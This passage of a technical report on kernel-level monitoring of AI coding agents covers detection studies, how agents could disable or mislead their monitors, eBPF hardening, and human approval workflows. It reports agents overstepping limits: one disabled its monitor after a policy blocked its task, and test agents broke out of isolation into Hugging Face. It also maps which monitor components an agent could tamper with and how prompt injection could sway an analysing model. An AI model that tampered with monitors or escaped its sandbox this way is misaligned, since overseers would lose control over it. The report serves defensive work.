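Falco did little better than chance because at least one of its rules fired in every session. Its score of 0.572 comes from counting how many different rules fired. The default rules suit servers, where an unexpected shell or a read of `/etc/passwd` is unusual, but Claude Code starts shells, reads that file and writes hidden temporary files in normal operation. The rule against untrusted programs starting a shell fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of attacks. King and colleagues could test only the default rules that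 their trace supported, and rules written for agents might do much better.

Combining the two kinds of evidence raised XGBoost's score by 0.10. The combined score was 0.988 when the training data included every attack family in the test, but it fell to 0.850 when the test used new kinds of attack.

All ten detectors did better with kernel and application evidence combined than with application evidence alone. Adding application data to kernel evidence clearly helped four detectors and clearly hurt the fine-tuned Llama model, while the other five results were within the margin of error. The results therefore support adding kernel data to an application monitor more strongly than the reverse. King and colleagues attribute Llama's drop to overfitting, meaning that it learned details of the application text that didn't carry over to new attacks.

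Llama's kernel-only score of 0.922 is the best in the table, but it depends heavily on the network addresses and `/tmp` file names included in the session summary it read. When the researchers hid most of these in both training and testing, the score fell to 0.759, about the same as XGBoost's 0.750. XGBoost never received names or addresses.

Some of this information would be useful in practice, since a strange destination is evidence of an attack. But researchers planted these attacks, and a model may have learned their naming habits. File names probably matter more than addresses here, because a Falco rule for the reserved address ranges used in the planted attacks fired in only 2.7% of attack sessions. A real attacker could choose ordinary file names, so 0.922 is probably too high for attacks from other sources.

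### What each layer misses

ACE also divides the attacks into 12 mechanics by what a sensor can observe. The next table gives the ten detectors' average AUROC for each mechanic, starting with those where kernel evidence had the largest advantage. These scores come from the easier test because some mechanics have too few sessions for a reliable result on unseen attacks.

| Attack mechanic | Attacks | Application | Kernel | Combined |
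|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration through logs | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Tampering with a tool's argument format | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Shell command injection | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Resource exhaustion | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Preference manipulation | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
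| Exfiltration by network redirect | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| File writes that injected text directs | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Multi-stage persistence | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Instructions hidden in tool descriptions | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Retrieval reference injection | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

In silent exfiltration, a tool does what the user asked but also reads a credential and writes it to a log. Neither action appears in the transcript, so the application detectors did only slightly better than chance. The kernel receives both the read and the write, and the kernel detectors scored 0.976.

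Retrieval injection is hard to detect from system calls. The agent retrieves a document containing a planted instruction, which changes only the text the agent produces. That text appears in the transcript, but the system calls look much like those of any session that retrieves a document and answers a question. Errico's two sales reports, which differed only in their recipient, would be hard for a kernel detector to tell apart for the same reason.

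Combining kernel data with the application record worked better than using either alone, but the benefit varied. Adding kernel data to the application record raised the score by 0.384 for silent exfiltration but by only 0.003 for directed file writes. Preference manipulation, which steers the agent's choices, was the only mechanic where neither layer alone reached 0.75, the threshold King and colleagues use for acceptable discrimination. The combined evidence reached it, but that result rests on only 29 attacks. The figures for audit-log poisoning are even less certain because they rest on 11 attacks.

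Some attacks left no sign in either layer. A tool can return false information, for example, or hide a message in the timing of its calls or in the spaces of a text. ACE includes such sessions but doesn't count them as attacks to detect, so they don't lower any of the scores above. A monitor would need other evidence to catch them, such as whether a tool's answer is true.

### Transfer to another agent

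A detector trained on Claude Code might have learned patterns specific to Claude Code instead of signs of an attack. To test this, King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, in a small Python harness they wrote. The detectors had been trained only on ACE sessions, but those included the same attack families, so the test did not cover new kinds of attack.

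| Detector | Evidence | Average over five families | Credential theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, 2 examples | Combined | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel | 0.849 | 0.605 |
| XGBoost | Combined | 0.842 | 0.718 |
| TabPFN | Combined | 0.662 | 0.418 |

TabPFN failed because of a single feature, the number of distinct paths under `/tmp`. Claude Code stores its temporary files there, so the count was above zero in every training session. The new harness keeps tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. That value never appeared in TabPFN's training data, but it strongly influenced the model's predictions. XGBoost could do without the feature because decision trees can ignore unhelpful features.

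An agent update could presumably cause the same failure, for instance by changing where the agent stores temporary files. A team that relies on a trained detector should therefore retest it after each update, including on harmless sessions.

The averages also don't show that all four detectors did worst on credential theft, where only Qwen did well. The new sessions used only 13 attack designs and seven harmless tasks, so Qwen's near-perfect result may just mean that these were easy to tell apart for a language model that could read the transcript.

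### Conditions of the ACE test

Several conditions of the experiment differ from how a company would monitor its agents.

- **Sensor:** strace recorded the calls, not an eBPF monitor. An eBPF program can record the same calls, so the scores should carry over if it loses no events. Nobody has tested this, and the study doesn't measure how much an eBPF monitor would slow the agent down.
- **Attacks:** The researchers planted every attack, and a local server accepted all outgoing connections. On a real network some connections would fail, which would change the pattern of calls.
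- **Timing:** The detectors scored each session after it had ended. The results don't show how early a detector could have raised an alarm, or whether it could have done so before data left the machine. AgentSight's case studies have the same limit.
- **Tampering:** strace ran in the same container as the agent, and the study assumes that the agent left it alone. The trace included calls to `ptrace`, which could reveal interference, but the detectors didn't use them.

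The sessions were also short, with a median of 8.8 seconds. Coding agents may work for hours, installing packages and running test suites. A few calls that steal a credential would make up a much smaller part of such a trace, and the ordinary work would vary much more. Because most of the detectors' evidence is session totals, this difference may be the main reason to expect lower scores in practice.

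The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, never carried out the attack in three of the 17 threat models because it refused, so ACE has no successful examples of those attacks.

### Language models as readers of host logs

The Qwen3 models in ACE were not trained on the sessions, so their results show what a general language model can do with kernel data. When told only to look for attacks, they scored 0.513 to 0.589 on unseen families, close to chance. When given descriptions of common attacks and 14 labelled examples, they scored 0.725 to 0.775.

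The three models were also less accurate when they read every event in order than when they read a short summary of the trace. With the attack descriptions but no examples, they averaged 0.583 on the full sequence and 0.669 on the summary.

In *From Alerts to Intelligence*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with logs from ordinary computers. They estimate that one set of logs contains about 33 million tokens, far more than any model they considered could take in at once. The models also relied on familiar names, recognising a well-known password-cracking tool but missing an attack tool that the attacker had renamed. When the logs contained no obvious attack, the models tended to flag uncommon but harmless activity.

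The system that Sun and colleagues built, SHIELD, therefore reduces the logs before the language model makes its final judgement:

1. A small model, trained on logs without attacks, scores how unusual each event is. SHIELD keeps at most three half-hour periods with the highest scores.
2. A language model picks out the most suspicious command lines from those periods.
3. SHIELD adds other events that involve the same processes, files or addresses, up to 500 in total.
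4. It looks up how often the commands occurred in the attack-free logs and adds these counts.
5. The language model lists the malicious items and writes an account of the attack.

SHIELD's precision, the share of flagged items that were malicious, was 98%, 69% and 96% on three public collections of logs. On the first collection, the best of three earlier detectors reached 32%, and the other two stayed below 1%. The detectors had few malicious items to find, since one part of that collection contains fewer than 50 among more than 800,000 processes, files and other items.

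SHIELD's results are encouraging for filtering logs before a language model reads them, but Sun and colleagues didn't test the method on agents. Its first and fourth steps assume that attack-free logs show what normal work looks like. An agent that writes new programs every day weakens that assumption, as it does for the sendmail method. SHIELD's limit of three half-hour periods could also leave out parts of an attack that an agent spreads over a day.

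### False alarms when attacks are rare

AUROC compares one attack with one harmless session, so unlike the number of false alarms, it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. In ACE, about 37% of the scored sessions were attacks, which is presumably far more than any company would find among its own sessions.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 10,000 agent sessions in a month, and 10 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions.

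- True alerts: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5, or about 500

About 1.6% of the alerts are real attacks. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, checking them all takes about 85 hours and finds eight of the ten attacks. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

In the ACE study's sessions with tampered MCP servers, XGBoost with combined evidence still caught 86% of the attacks when King and colleagues used a stricter setting that allowed at most 1% false alarms. In the invented company, that would mean about nine true alerts and 88 false ones, which a reviewer could get through in two working days. The test favoured the detector, because similar attacks appeared in its training data and the researchers set the threshold on the same sessions they used to measure the detection rate.

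Qwen3-80B's results show how little AUROC can reveal about detection under a strict limit on false alarms. At its normal threshold, the model caught 73% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the other sessions. With false alarms limited to at most 5%, it caught 0.7% of the attacks, because it had given many sessions exactly the same confidence and no threshold could separate them. Its AUROC in the easier test, which covered all kinds of attack, was still 0.835.

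A company could use scores like these to decide which sessions a person should review first. Using them to stop agents automatically would be much more disruptive, since the detector in the invented example would interrupt about 500 harmless sessions to stop eight attacks.

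## Whether the monitored agent can disable or mislead its monitor

In the ACE study, King and colleagues assumed that the agent would not tamper with their tracing tool, which is a risky assumption when an agent can run any shell command. Jozu, which sells a product to prevent such tampering, claims that an agent in an early test disabled its monitor because a policy was blocking its task (Help Net Security, *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*).

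On a carefully configured machine, an agent running under an ordinary account cannot directly alter a kernel monitor. An agent with administrator privileges can usually switch the monitor off, though some newer designs try to prevent this. An agent needs no special privileges to mislead a language model that reads the agent's text.

### What the agent would have to alter

Computer-security researchers have long judged access checks by three criteria, credited to James Anderson: programs can't bypass the check, they can't tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied these criteria to agents and concluded that rules written in a prompt meet none of them. A kernel hook meets the first criterion for the operations it covers. Whether it meets the second depends on who can access the monitor's components.

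Those parts belong to the monitor's trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly and stay uncompromised for a guarantee to hold. A refusal at an LSM hook depends on the kernel, the attached program, its maps and the policy the loader installed. A complete record also depends on the event stream and the stored log. If the overseer relies on a model's verdict about the session, that model is also part of the trusted computing base.

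| Component | What the agent would need to alter it | What keeps the agent out | What fails if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | Write access to its file, or permission to stop or debug its process | A separate account; an integrity check before the loader runs | The next start may install a different monitor |
| Attached programs | Administrative control over eBPF, or over the files that pin the programs | No capabilities; restricted program loading | Records and denials |
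| Maps | An open descriptor, access to a pinned file, or administrative control over eBPF | Closed descriptors; private pinned files; no capabilities | Records or denials, while the monitor still appears to run |
| Policy files | Write access | Files owned by another account; signatures | Denials, from the next time the monitor loads the policy |
| Event stream | No privilege to overload it; control over the reader to stop it | Filtering in the kernel; separate buffers; counts of lost events | Records |
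| Stored log | Write access, or root on the machine that holds it | A copy on another machine, with separate credentials | Records of past events |
| Analysing model | No privilege, if it reads text that the agent wrote | Less agent text; limits on what the model may decide | The verdict |

Some monitors deliberately let the agent change their data. ActPlane, for example, accepts new rules from the agent through a ring buffer, so the checker that rejects harmful changes is part of its trusted computing base. A fault in that checker could be as serious as a stolen administrator password.

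### Accounts and capabilities

The simplest protection is to run the agent and the monitor under different accounts. A Linux process can stop other processes of the same user and, depending on the machine's settings, debug them. It can also change that user's files. If a developer starts both the agent and a user-space monitor from one account, the agent can interfere with the monitor in these ways unless something else separates them. Landlock can separate them by preventing a restricted process from signalling or debugging processes outside its restrictions.

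A separate account helps only if it lacks administrator privileges in practice. An account that can use sudo without a password, or control the container manager, can usually become root. The launcher should also empty the agent's capability sets, including the bounding set, because several capabilities could let the agent interfere with the monitor. CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON, CAP_NET_ADMIN and the broader CAP_SYS_ADMIN give access to eBPF. CAP_SYS_MODULE and CAP_SYS_BOOT give access to the kernel itself. CAP_SYS_PTRACE and CAP_KILL expose the monitor's processes, and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE exposes its policy files and logs.

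An agent that investigates slow network traffic might have a good reason to use eBPF. But *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) criticises CAP_BPF and similar capabilities as too coarse, because a process that holds them can load programs at many kernel hooks. An overseer can't use these capabilities alone to allow only one harmless measurement. It's safer to have another program take the measurement and give the agent the result, or to let the agent work in a virtual machine with its own kernel.

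If a system lets unprivileged processes load eBPF programs, an administrator can turn this off with either a setting that can be reversed while the machine is running or one that lasts until it restarts. The second is better for a machine that runs agents, because even someone who later gains root cannot undo it without a restart.

Finally, the launcher should close every file descriptor that the agent doesn't need. An open descriptor for a map gives access to the map, regardless of which account the process uses.

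### Protection against an administrator

These measures don't help if the agent becomes root. *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (Trail of Bits, 2023) points out that eBPF began as a tool for networking and debugging, where the administrator is a trusted user who may remove any program. A security monitor may have to restrict that administrator.

Cloudflare uses eBPF programs at LSM hooks to restrict privileged users, but those users could remove the restrictions by unloading the programs. Lawler (2023), a Cloudflare employee, raised this problem on a kernel mailing list in *BPF LSM prevent program unload*. It was still open in 2026. The LWN article *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering* reports that Christian Brauner asked at a summit of kernel developers that year for a way to prevent anyone from removing such programs or altering their private data.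 He wants this for systemd's own use of eBPF.

The US National Security Agency's SeaBee project addresses the same problem. Its *Threat Model* aims to protect a user-space process and its eBPF programs from anything a privileged user could do to interrupt them. The threats it lists are signals, debugging, unauthorised changes to maps, and the deletion of pinned programs and maps. It also mentions trusted loading of kernel modules. The list is useful for checking other monitors, because an attacker who can change a monitor's maps could change what it enforces even if its process is protected.

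Another approach is to restrict which programs the kernel accepts. Linux gained support for signed eBPF programs in version 6.18. The monitor's developer or the machine's operator signs a program with a private key, and the kernel can check the signature before the program runs. A process running as root then can't load a replacement without the key.

Signing is harder if a monitor generates its programs on the machine, because nobody can sign them beforehand. A presentation at the Linux Plumbers Conference describes two solutions. In one, a package manager signs the loader on another machine, and an LSM program lets that verified loader install unsigned programs. In the other, the machine holds a second signing key, approved in advance by the main one, and only trusted loaders may use it. Both make the loader's integrity more important because they move trust from the individual program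 to the loader.

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), another Linux security module, can help protect the loader. According to Microsoft's *Threat Model*, IPE checks executable code against an approved signature or digest before it runs. A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the digest. This should stop an altered loader from starting, but the loader's running process still needs protection from signals and debugging.

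Signatures also give little assurance about what happens after loading. *[PATCH 01/11] hornet* (2026) changes a security module that checks signed eBPF programs. According to the documentation in the patch, the module doesn't cover a compromised signing key or attacks after the kernel has loaded and verified a program. A monitor's maps and signing key therefore still need protection, even if its program is correctly signed.

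### Starting and updating in the right order

Restrictions on loading don't remove programs that are already there, so the order in which things start matters:

1. The machine starts the monitor's loader, which installs the programs and the policy.
2. The loader reads back what it installed and lists any other eBPF programs in the kernel. An unexplained program is a reason to stop.
3. The operator's start-up script restricts further program loading.
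4. The monitor sends a test event and waits for confirmation from the machine that stores the log.
5. The launcher starts the agent.

ContractWarden, for example, enforces the last step with a gate that holds the agent's first process until its limits are in force. A late start can also leave a lasting gap in a monitor that tracks the agent's process tree, because the monitor may never add a child process that the agent had already created.

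Lawler describes a loader that updates policies by installing the new ones before unloading the old ones, so a policy is always in force. For a short time both apply, and an operation has to satisfy the stricter of the two. When a session ends, the launcher should stop all the agent's processes before removing the monitor.

### Shirudo

In November 2026, OpenAI and the network company Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source system that combines several of these protections. It is mainly meant to protect servers from known vulnerabilities until operators can install a patch. An operator loads a small eBPF program, called a shield, which blocks the operation an attack needs. In the published demonstration, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a shield for a flaw in Java, and the shield blocked an attack on a search server without a restart.

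Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* points out that this was a single test by Shirudo's developers. The project is still pre-release and needs a specially patched kernel and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Linuxiac lists sandboxing AI agents and monitoring running systems among its intended uses, though it isn't designed mainly for watching agents.

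Unlike most eBPF monitors, Shirudo restricts root's access to the `bpf` system call. Cybersecurity360's *Shirudo di OpenAI e Cisco*, which examines the project's documentation, reports that only loaders signed with the operator's key may use the call, even as root. Shirudo also has no permanently running background process, so an attacker can't disable its protection by stopping one.

The TPM supports a record of which shields an operator loaded or removed. A TPM contains registers that software can extend but can't set to a chosen value. For each new entry e, the chip computes

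register(new) = H(register(old) ‖ e)

where H produces a digest and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The chip can sign the current value and send it to another machine. If someone then deletes an entry from the ordinary list of events, recomputing the register from that list gives a different result. Root can delete the list, but can't make a shortened version match the signed value.

Cybersecurity360 also describes the limits of this evidence. Only the parts that the TPM signs count as proof, and Shirudo's other monitoring data carries no proof of its origin. The event file becomes unreadable above 8 MiB, which the developers list as a fault to fix. The record can show that the machine loaded a certain signed shield, but not that the shield was correct. Root can also roll a shield back to an older version, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the shield is current.

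Much therefore depends on who holds the signing key. The documentation Cybersecurity360 examined describes a key stored in a file on the operator's computer, with no requirement for a hardware key store or a second person's approval. OpenAI says that security teams control what gets deployed, while Isovalent, the Cisco company behind Tetragon, says the degree of autonomy in deployment can vary. An agent that could both write and sign shields would be part of the trusted computing base, so if that agent is also being monitored, someone else should hold the key.

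Shirudo may also conflict with existing monitors. Cruzado's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* reports, based on the project's interoperability documentation, that Tetragon and Falco's eBPF drivers can't load their programs while Shirudo is enforcing its controls, and that the networking software Cilium won't start. The `bpf` restriction that Cybersecurity360 describes would explain why other loaders fail. Neither article describes an independent test, and the project is pre-release and could still change.

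If the report is right, AgentSight, ActPlane and ContractWarden would probably fail too, because they also load eBPF programs. A company would have to choose between them and Shirudo, or find a way to authorise their loaders. The restriction shouldn't affect Sandlock, which uses Landlock and ordinary seccomp filters, because neither goes through the `bpf` call.

### Losing a record and losing a denial

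A monitor can refuse an operation even if the record of it is lost. An LSM program does this when the ring buffer is full, or when the program that reads the buffer crashes while the kernel programs remain pinned.

If the monitor only records events, the overseer may never learn about one that is lost. If a user-space program has to judge an event before anything responds to it, a lost event also gets no response. When a seccomp supervisor exits, however, later system calls that need its decision return an error.

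A full map can be worse than a full buffer. Suppose a monitor keeps the process IDs of the agent's descendants in a map with room for 10,000 entries. Once the map is full, the monitor can't add the next child process. It then doesn't apply its rules to that child or include it in its records, while everything else looks normal. The monitor should block the creation of any process it can't track. If it can't do that, it should at least report the failure through a counter that doesn't depend on the full map.

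The kernel program can make lost records detectable by numbering each event before it tries to write it to the buffer. If the log goes from event 40,250 to event 40,312, the 61 events between them are missing. Lost events at the end of a session leave no such gap because no later event follows them, so the kernel program should also send its current count at regular intervals and when the session ends. If the count is 40,400 and the last event in the log is 40,380, another 20 events are missing.

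A reviewer can't judge how much a loss matters from the total number of lost events. Losing the records of 61 library file reads during a build is a nuisance, but losing the record of one attempt to load a kernel module could hide the most important event in the session. Separate counts for each type of event would let the reviewer distinguish these cases. The monitor can also give rare, serious events their own buffer, so that a burst of ordinary activity can't displace them. Agents can produce extreme bursts, as in the ACE attack sessions that each started more than 20,000 programs.

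The overseer also needs a rule for what to do when the monitor loses events. If an agent is only editing a copy of some code, its session can continue with a note that the record is incomplete. If the agent has access to customer data, it may be better to pause it until the monitor catches up. The monitor shouldn't label either session clean, because missing events aren't evidence of harmless behaviour.

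An event can also reach the monitor with misleading details. If a monitor copies a file name from a program's memory, the program may change the name before the kernel uses it, which is another form of the check-to-use race. Tetragon therefore attaches hooks deeper in the kernel, where it can read the kernel's own data structures, which ordinary programs can't alter. This also avoids gaps in the data when the program's memory isn't available to read.

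### Logs on another machine

Root can change any ordinary file on the same machine, including a log. The monitor should therefore send events to another machine as they occur, using credentials that let it add entries but not change or delete them. The agent shouldn't have access to those credentials or to the account that manages the second machine.

Sending events to another machine protects only those already sent. If the monitor sends its events every five seconds, an attacker who gains control of the monitored machine might destroy the last five seconds of events, and any others delayed by a slow connection. The monitor should therefore send privilege alerts immediately. The receiving machine should also raise an alarm if the regular counts stop arriving, since that could mean a network fault or a disabled monitor.

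Signatures can reveal later changes to the log. The security documentation of Stella Ops, a small software project, describes a collector that divides its log into signed chunks. Each chunk contains the previous chunk's identifier, so a deleted chunk leaves a break in the chain. The design adds timestamps from an external transparency log, a register that outsiders can check for changes.

A chain of this kind doesn't show whether the events were true when the collector signed them, so an attacker who controls the collector could sign false events in the correct order. Cutting off the end of the log also leaves a valid, shorter chain, and the cut can't be detected unless another machine has a record of how long the chain should be.

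### Models that read the agent's text

A model that analyses the agent's activity is easier to mislead than a kernel program because the agent can influence it by writing text. AgentSight's second model reads prompts and replies along with the system events. A reply, a code comment or a web page the agent copied may contain text addressed to that model, such as a false explanation for a suspicious connection or an instruction to report the session as harmless. The agent may not intend to mislead the monitor, since an attacker could have written the text.

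Li and colleagues studied this problem while comparing coding agents with operating systems. They looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged 11 to be equivalent and 65 to be missing, including an audit record that the agent can't alter. They then ran 13 experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

A model-based permission monitor reads text that the agent controls, so the agent can influence its judgement even if the monitor runs as a separate process with its own account. Such a monitor therefore fails Anderson's second criterion. The experiments tested only whether a boundary holds, so they don't show how often agents could mislead such a monitor in practice.

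All three agents accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a message from the user when they resumed the session. A monitor that compares an agent's actions with the requests in this transcript could therefore match an action to a request the user never made. Reading the traffic to the model's provider wouldn't solve this, because the forged message would appear there too. The harness should instead send each request to protected storage when the user enters it, and the monitor should use that copy. The monitor should also take times from the kernel, since all three agents accepted a time supplied by a tool.

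An analysing model that sees only kernel evidence doesn't read the agent's transcript, but it still reads some of the agent's text. File names, command lines and host names come from programs that the agent runs, and any of them could contain instructions that the model follows. Telling the model to ignore such instructions is weak protection, because attackers have repeatedly bypassed defences that rely on a model to recognise hostile input, first with image classifiers and later with language models.

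A detector that receives only numbers can't follow a written instruction. After the researchers in the ACE study hid most file names and addresses, the fine-tuned Llama model did about as well on kernel evidence as XGBoost, which received only numbers. Removing the text may therefore reduce accuracy by less than Llama's best score suggests. An agent can still change the totals a numerical detector receives by behaving differently, which can make the detector misjudge the session.

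The overseer can limit the damage from a misled model by restricting what the model controls. Violations of explicit rules, such as an attempt to load a kernel module, should reach a reviewer regardless of the model's output. The model could raise the priority of other events or explain them, but it shouldn't be able to delete records, change the policy or override a denial. It also doesn't need tools or network access except to return its answer.

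This still leaves the cases that no rule covers. A misled model might describe the 40 MB push to the git server as a routine backup, and a reviewer who trusts the description would never open the record. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the sessions the model labels harmless, using the kernel events and the protected copy of the user's request.

Reports that an agent has stopped need a similar check. Li and colleagues found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper instead of the process doing the work, so the agent's software may report a task as stopped while that process is still running. Before anyone treats the session as over, the monitor should confirm from the kernel's record that every process in the agent's tree has exited.

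## How kernel events reach people who can act on them

A protected record of an agent's actions prevents nothing by itself. Someone with the authority to stop the agent has to learn of an event and judge whether it matters, usually long after it is over. In one of the earlier examples, a library loaded by a Python project's tests tries to connect to an unlisted public address. This example can show the steps between an event and that person's judgment.

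### From the hook to a decision

During the tests, the agent's programs may connect only to the machine they run on. When the library calls `connect`, an eBPF program at an LSM hook blocks the connection and writes a record. Other systems add to the record before anyone reads it. The values in the table are invented.

| Part of the record | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time and result | 14:02:07, refused | Kernel |
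| Process and its parents | Python, started by a shell | Kernel |
| Destination | 203.0.113.40, port 443 | Kernel |
| Process group | cgroup 8841 | Kernel |
| Host name | stats.example.com | DNS log |
| Session and owner | Session 512, a developer's name | Launcher |
| Task | Repair a failing login test | Protected copy of the user's request |
| Rule | During tests, this machine only | Policy file |

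The cgroup links kernel events to the agent's session, its task and the person responsible. The launcher puts each agent in a new cgroup and stores the cgroup's number with those details. The kernel's user ID can't replace this link because many agents may run under one service account. If the launcher doesn't store the link, the reviewer has an accurate record of a connection but doesn't know whose task caused it.

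The monitor also has to group events before it alerts anyone. If a library retries every second, the reviewer should receive one alert with a count of the retries. *Your AI Agent Is Indistinguishable From Malware*, a vendor's account of its kernel sensor, reports more than 16,000 events while one agent installed and used 223 add-ons, about 72 for each. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that analyses the processes, scripts and libraries of hosted agents and shows its findings in the same console as a company's other security alerts.

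In this case, the alert goes to the developer who started the task. She finds that the library sends usage statistics, so she turns that feature off and leaves the rule as it is.

The developer's decision should go into the protected log too. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes approval receipts that record who decided what, when, for which workflow and through which system. The design also records what the system relied on when it acted. Here, that would be her belief that the traffic was only usage statistics. If the address later turns out to belong to an attacker, investigators will know which assumption to check in other sessions.

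### What the kernel can't tell the reviewer

The kernel's record doesn't show whether the task needed the connection, who runs the server or what the library would have sent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, gives an approver the requester's identity, the reason for the request, its exact arguments and a preview of the changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds instructions for undoing the action.

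A preview works well for a change to a configuration file, but it can't show what an unknown server will do with the data it receives. For a network connection, a list of the sensitive files that the agent's processes have already read would be more useful, and the kernel can supply it. The stated reason for an action usually comes from the agent, so the reviewer should see it labeled as a claim, next to the user's original request and the kernel's record.

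Deciding how much one approval should cover is also hard. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code, Cursor and several other tools prompt the user to approve each command by default. A person who approves `pytest` therefore also approves every connection the tests make, without seeing any of them. Prompting for every `connect` call could produce hundreds of prompts for one command. Prompting once for each new destination in a session would be a reasonable compromise.

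The approval should then apply only to what the reviewer saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to a digest of the tool's name and arguments, and the approval expires. An approval for a connection could cover one session, program, address and port. *Faramesh* (2026), a system for controlling agents' actions, evaluates an action again after a person approves it. The second evaluation matters if another of the agent's processes reads customer records while the request is waiting, because a connection that was harmless when the developer opened the request may be harmful by the time she answers.

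The agent must not be able to answer its own approval requests. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) sets three conditions for high-risk approvals: the channel is outside the agent's environment, the agent can neither read nor write to it, and the approver needs a separate authentication factor. None of the four commercial platforms in its comparison enforced all three. An approval prompt in the agent's own terminal fails the first two conditions, but a request sent to the reviewer's phone could meet all three.

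### Comparing the responses

The developer had time to investigate because the kernel had already refused the connection. Her situation would have been different with another automatic response.

| Response | When it takes effect | Can someone reverse it? | Harm to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | When someone reads the log | There is nothing to reverse | None |
| Warn the agent | When the model next receives a message | Yes | A distraction |
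| Hold for approval | Before the operation | Yes | The program waits and may give up |
| Deny | Before the operation | Yes, if the program can try again | One step fails, and perhaps the whole build |
| Kill the process | Quickly, but sometimes after the operation | No | Unsaved work is lost, and files may be incomplete |
| Freeze the process tree | Quickly, but not instantly | Yes | All the agent's work stops, and connections may time out |

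Linux can freeze a cgroup, which stops every process in it until someone resumes them. Freezing keeps the processes' memory available to an investigator and also stops agent processes that could continue if the monitor killed only one. But it doesn't affect processes outside the cgroup, such as a job that cron starts later, or work the agent has already started on another machine.

Denying an undeclared connection is usually the best first response, because it happens before any data leaves and the developer can still allow the address later. Freezing is better when an agent has unexpectedly gained privileges, because the agent could do almost anything next. An investigator can save the evidence and then kill the frozen processes.

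*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. Sorting the actions is the difficult part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists sending an email as a recoverable action that needs only a notification, but neither an email nor an uploaded file can be recalled reliably, so actions that send data off the machine should need a person's approval.

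The right response also depends on where the agent is working. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* requires approval for deletions in development and forbids them in production. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. Otherwise an agent could change its own permission settings.

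A series of denials deserves more attention than one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* hands the case to a person after repeated denials. A monitor could do the same if the library in the example tried other addresses after the first refusal.

### Sysdig AI Defense

Vendors are moving from alerts to intervention. Sysdig, a security company whose products build on Falco, announced a service in March 2026 that detected risky behaviour by coding agents (Sysdig, 2026). The service's successor, Sysdig AI Defense, became generally available in November 2026 and can also allow an action, hold it for approval or block it.

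Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* describes a product that combines kernel monitoring with instrumentation inside the harness. The product compares what the agent set out to do with what it did and what its credentials can reach. Reading a test environment's credential might therefore pass, while reading the production admin key counts as an incident. If the product fails to block an action, it kills the process, so Sysdig evidently doesn't expect blocking to work every time.

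The product links each agent to a responsible person and records which policy applied and who signed off. Policies start in alert mode, so a company can see how often a rule would interrupt legitimate work before enforcing it.

Sysdig reports about seven processes at the kernel level for every action an agent writes in its log. The company calls this an early insight and doesn't say how many sessions or what kind of work the figure is based on. The figure illustrates how much a tool log can omit, but the ratio isn't reliable for other agents. Help Net Security also gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't explain what happens to a held action if nobody responds.

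### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI shows how long it can take to act on an alert. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to be isolated. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published the following timeline in its August technical report.

| Date, 2026 | Event | What people did |
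|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported network scanning inside the research environment | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service, and responders found unauthorised administrator access | They took the service offline, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
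| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related activity | Responders investigated and began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection |

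OpenAI discovered its agents' role nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. The 19 July alert came more than eight days after the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. Another five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained root access on a host machine.

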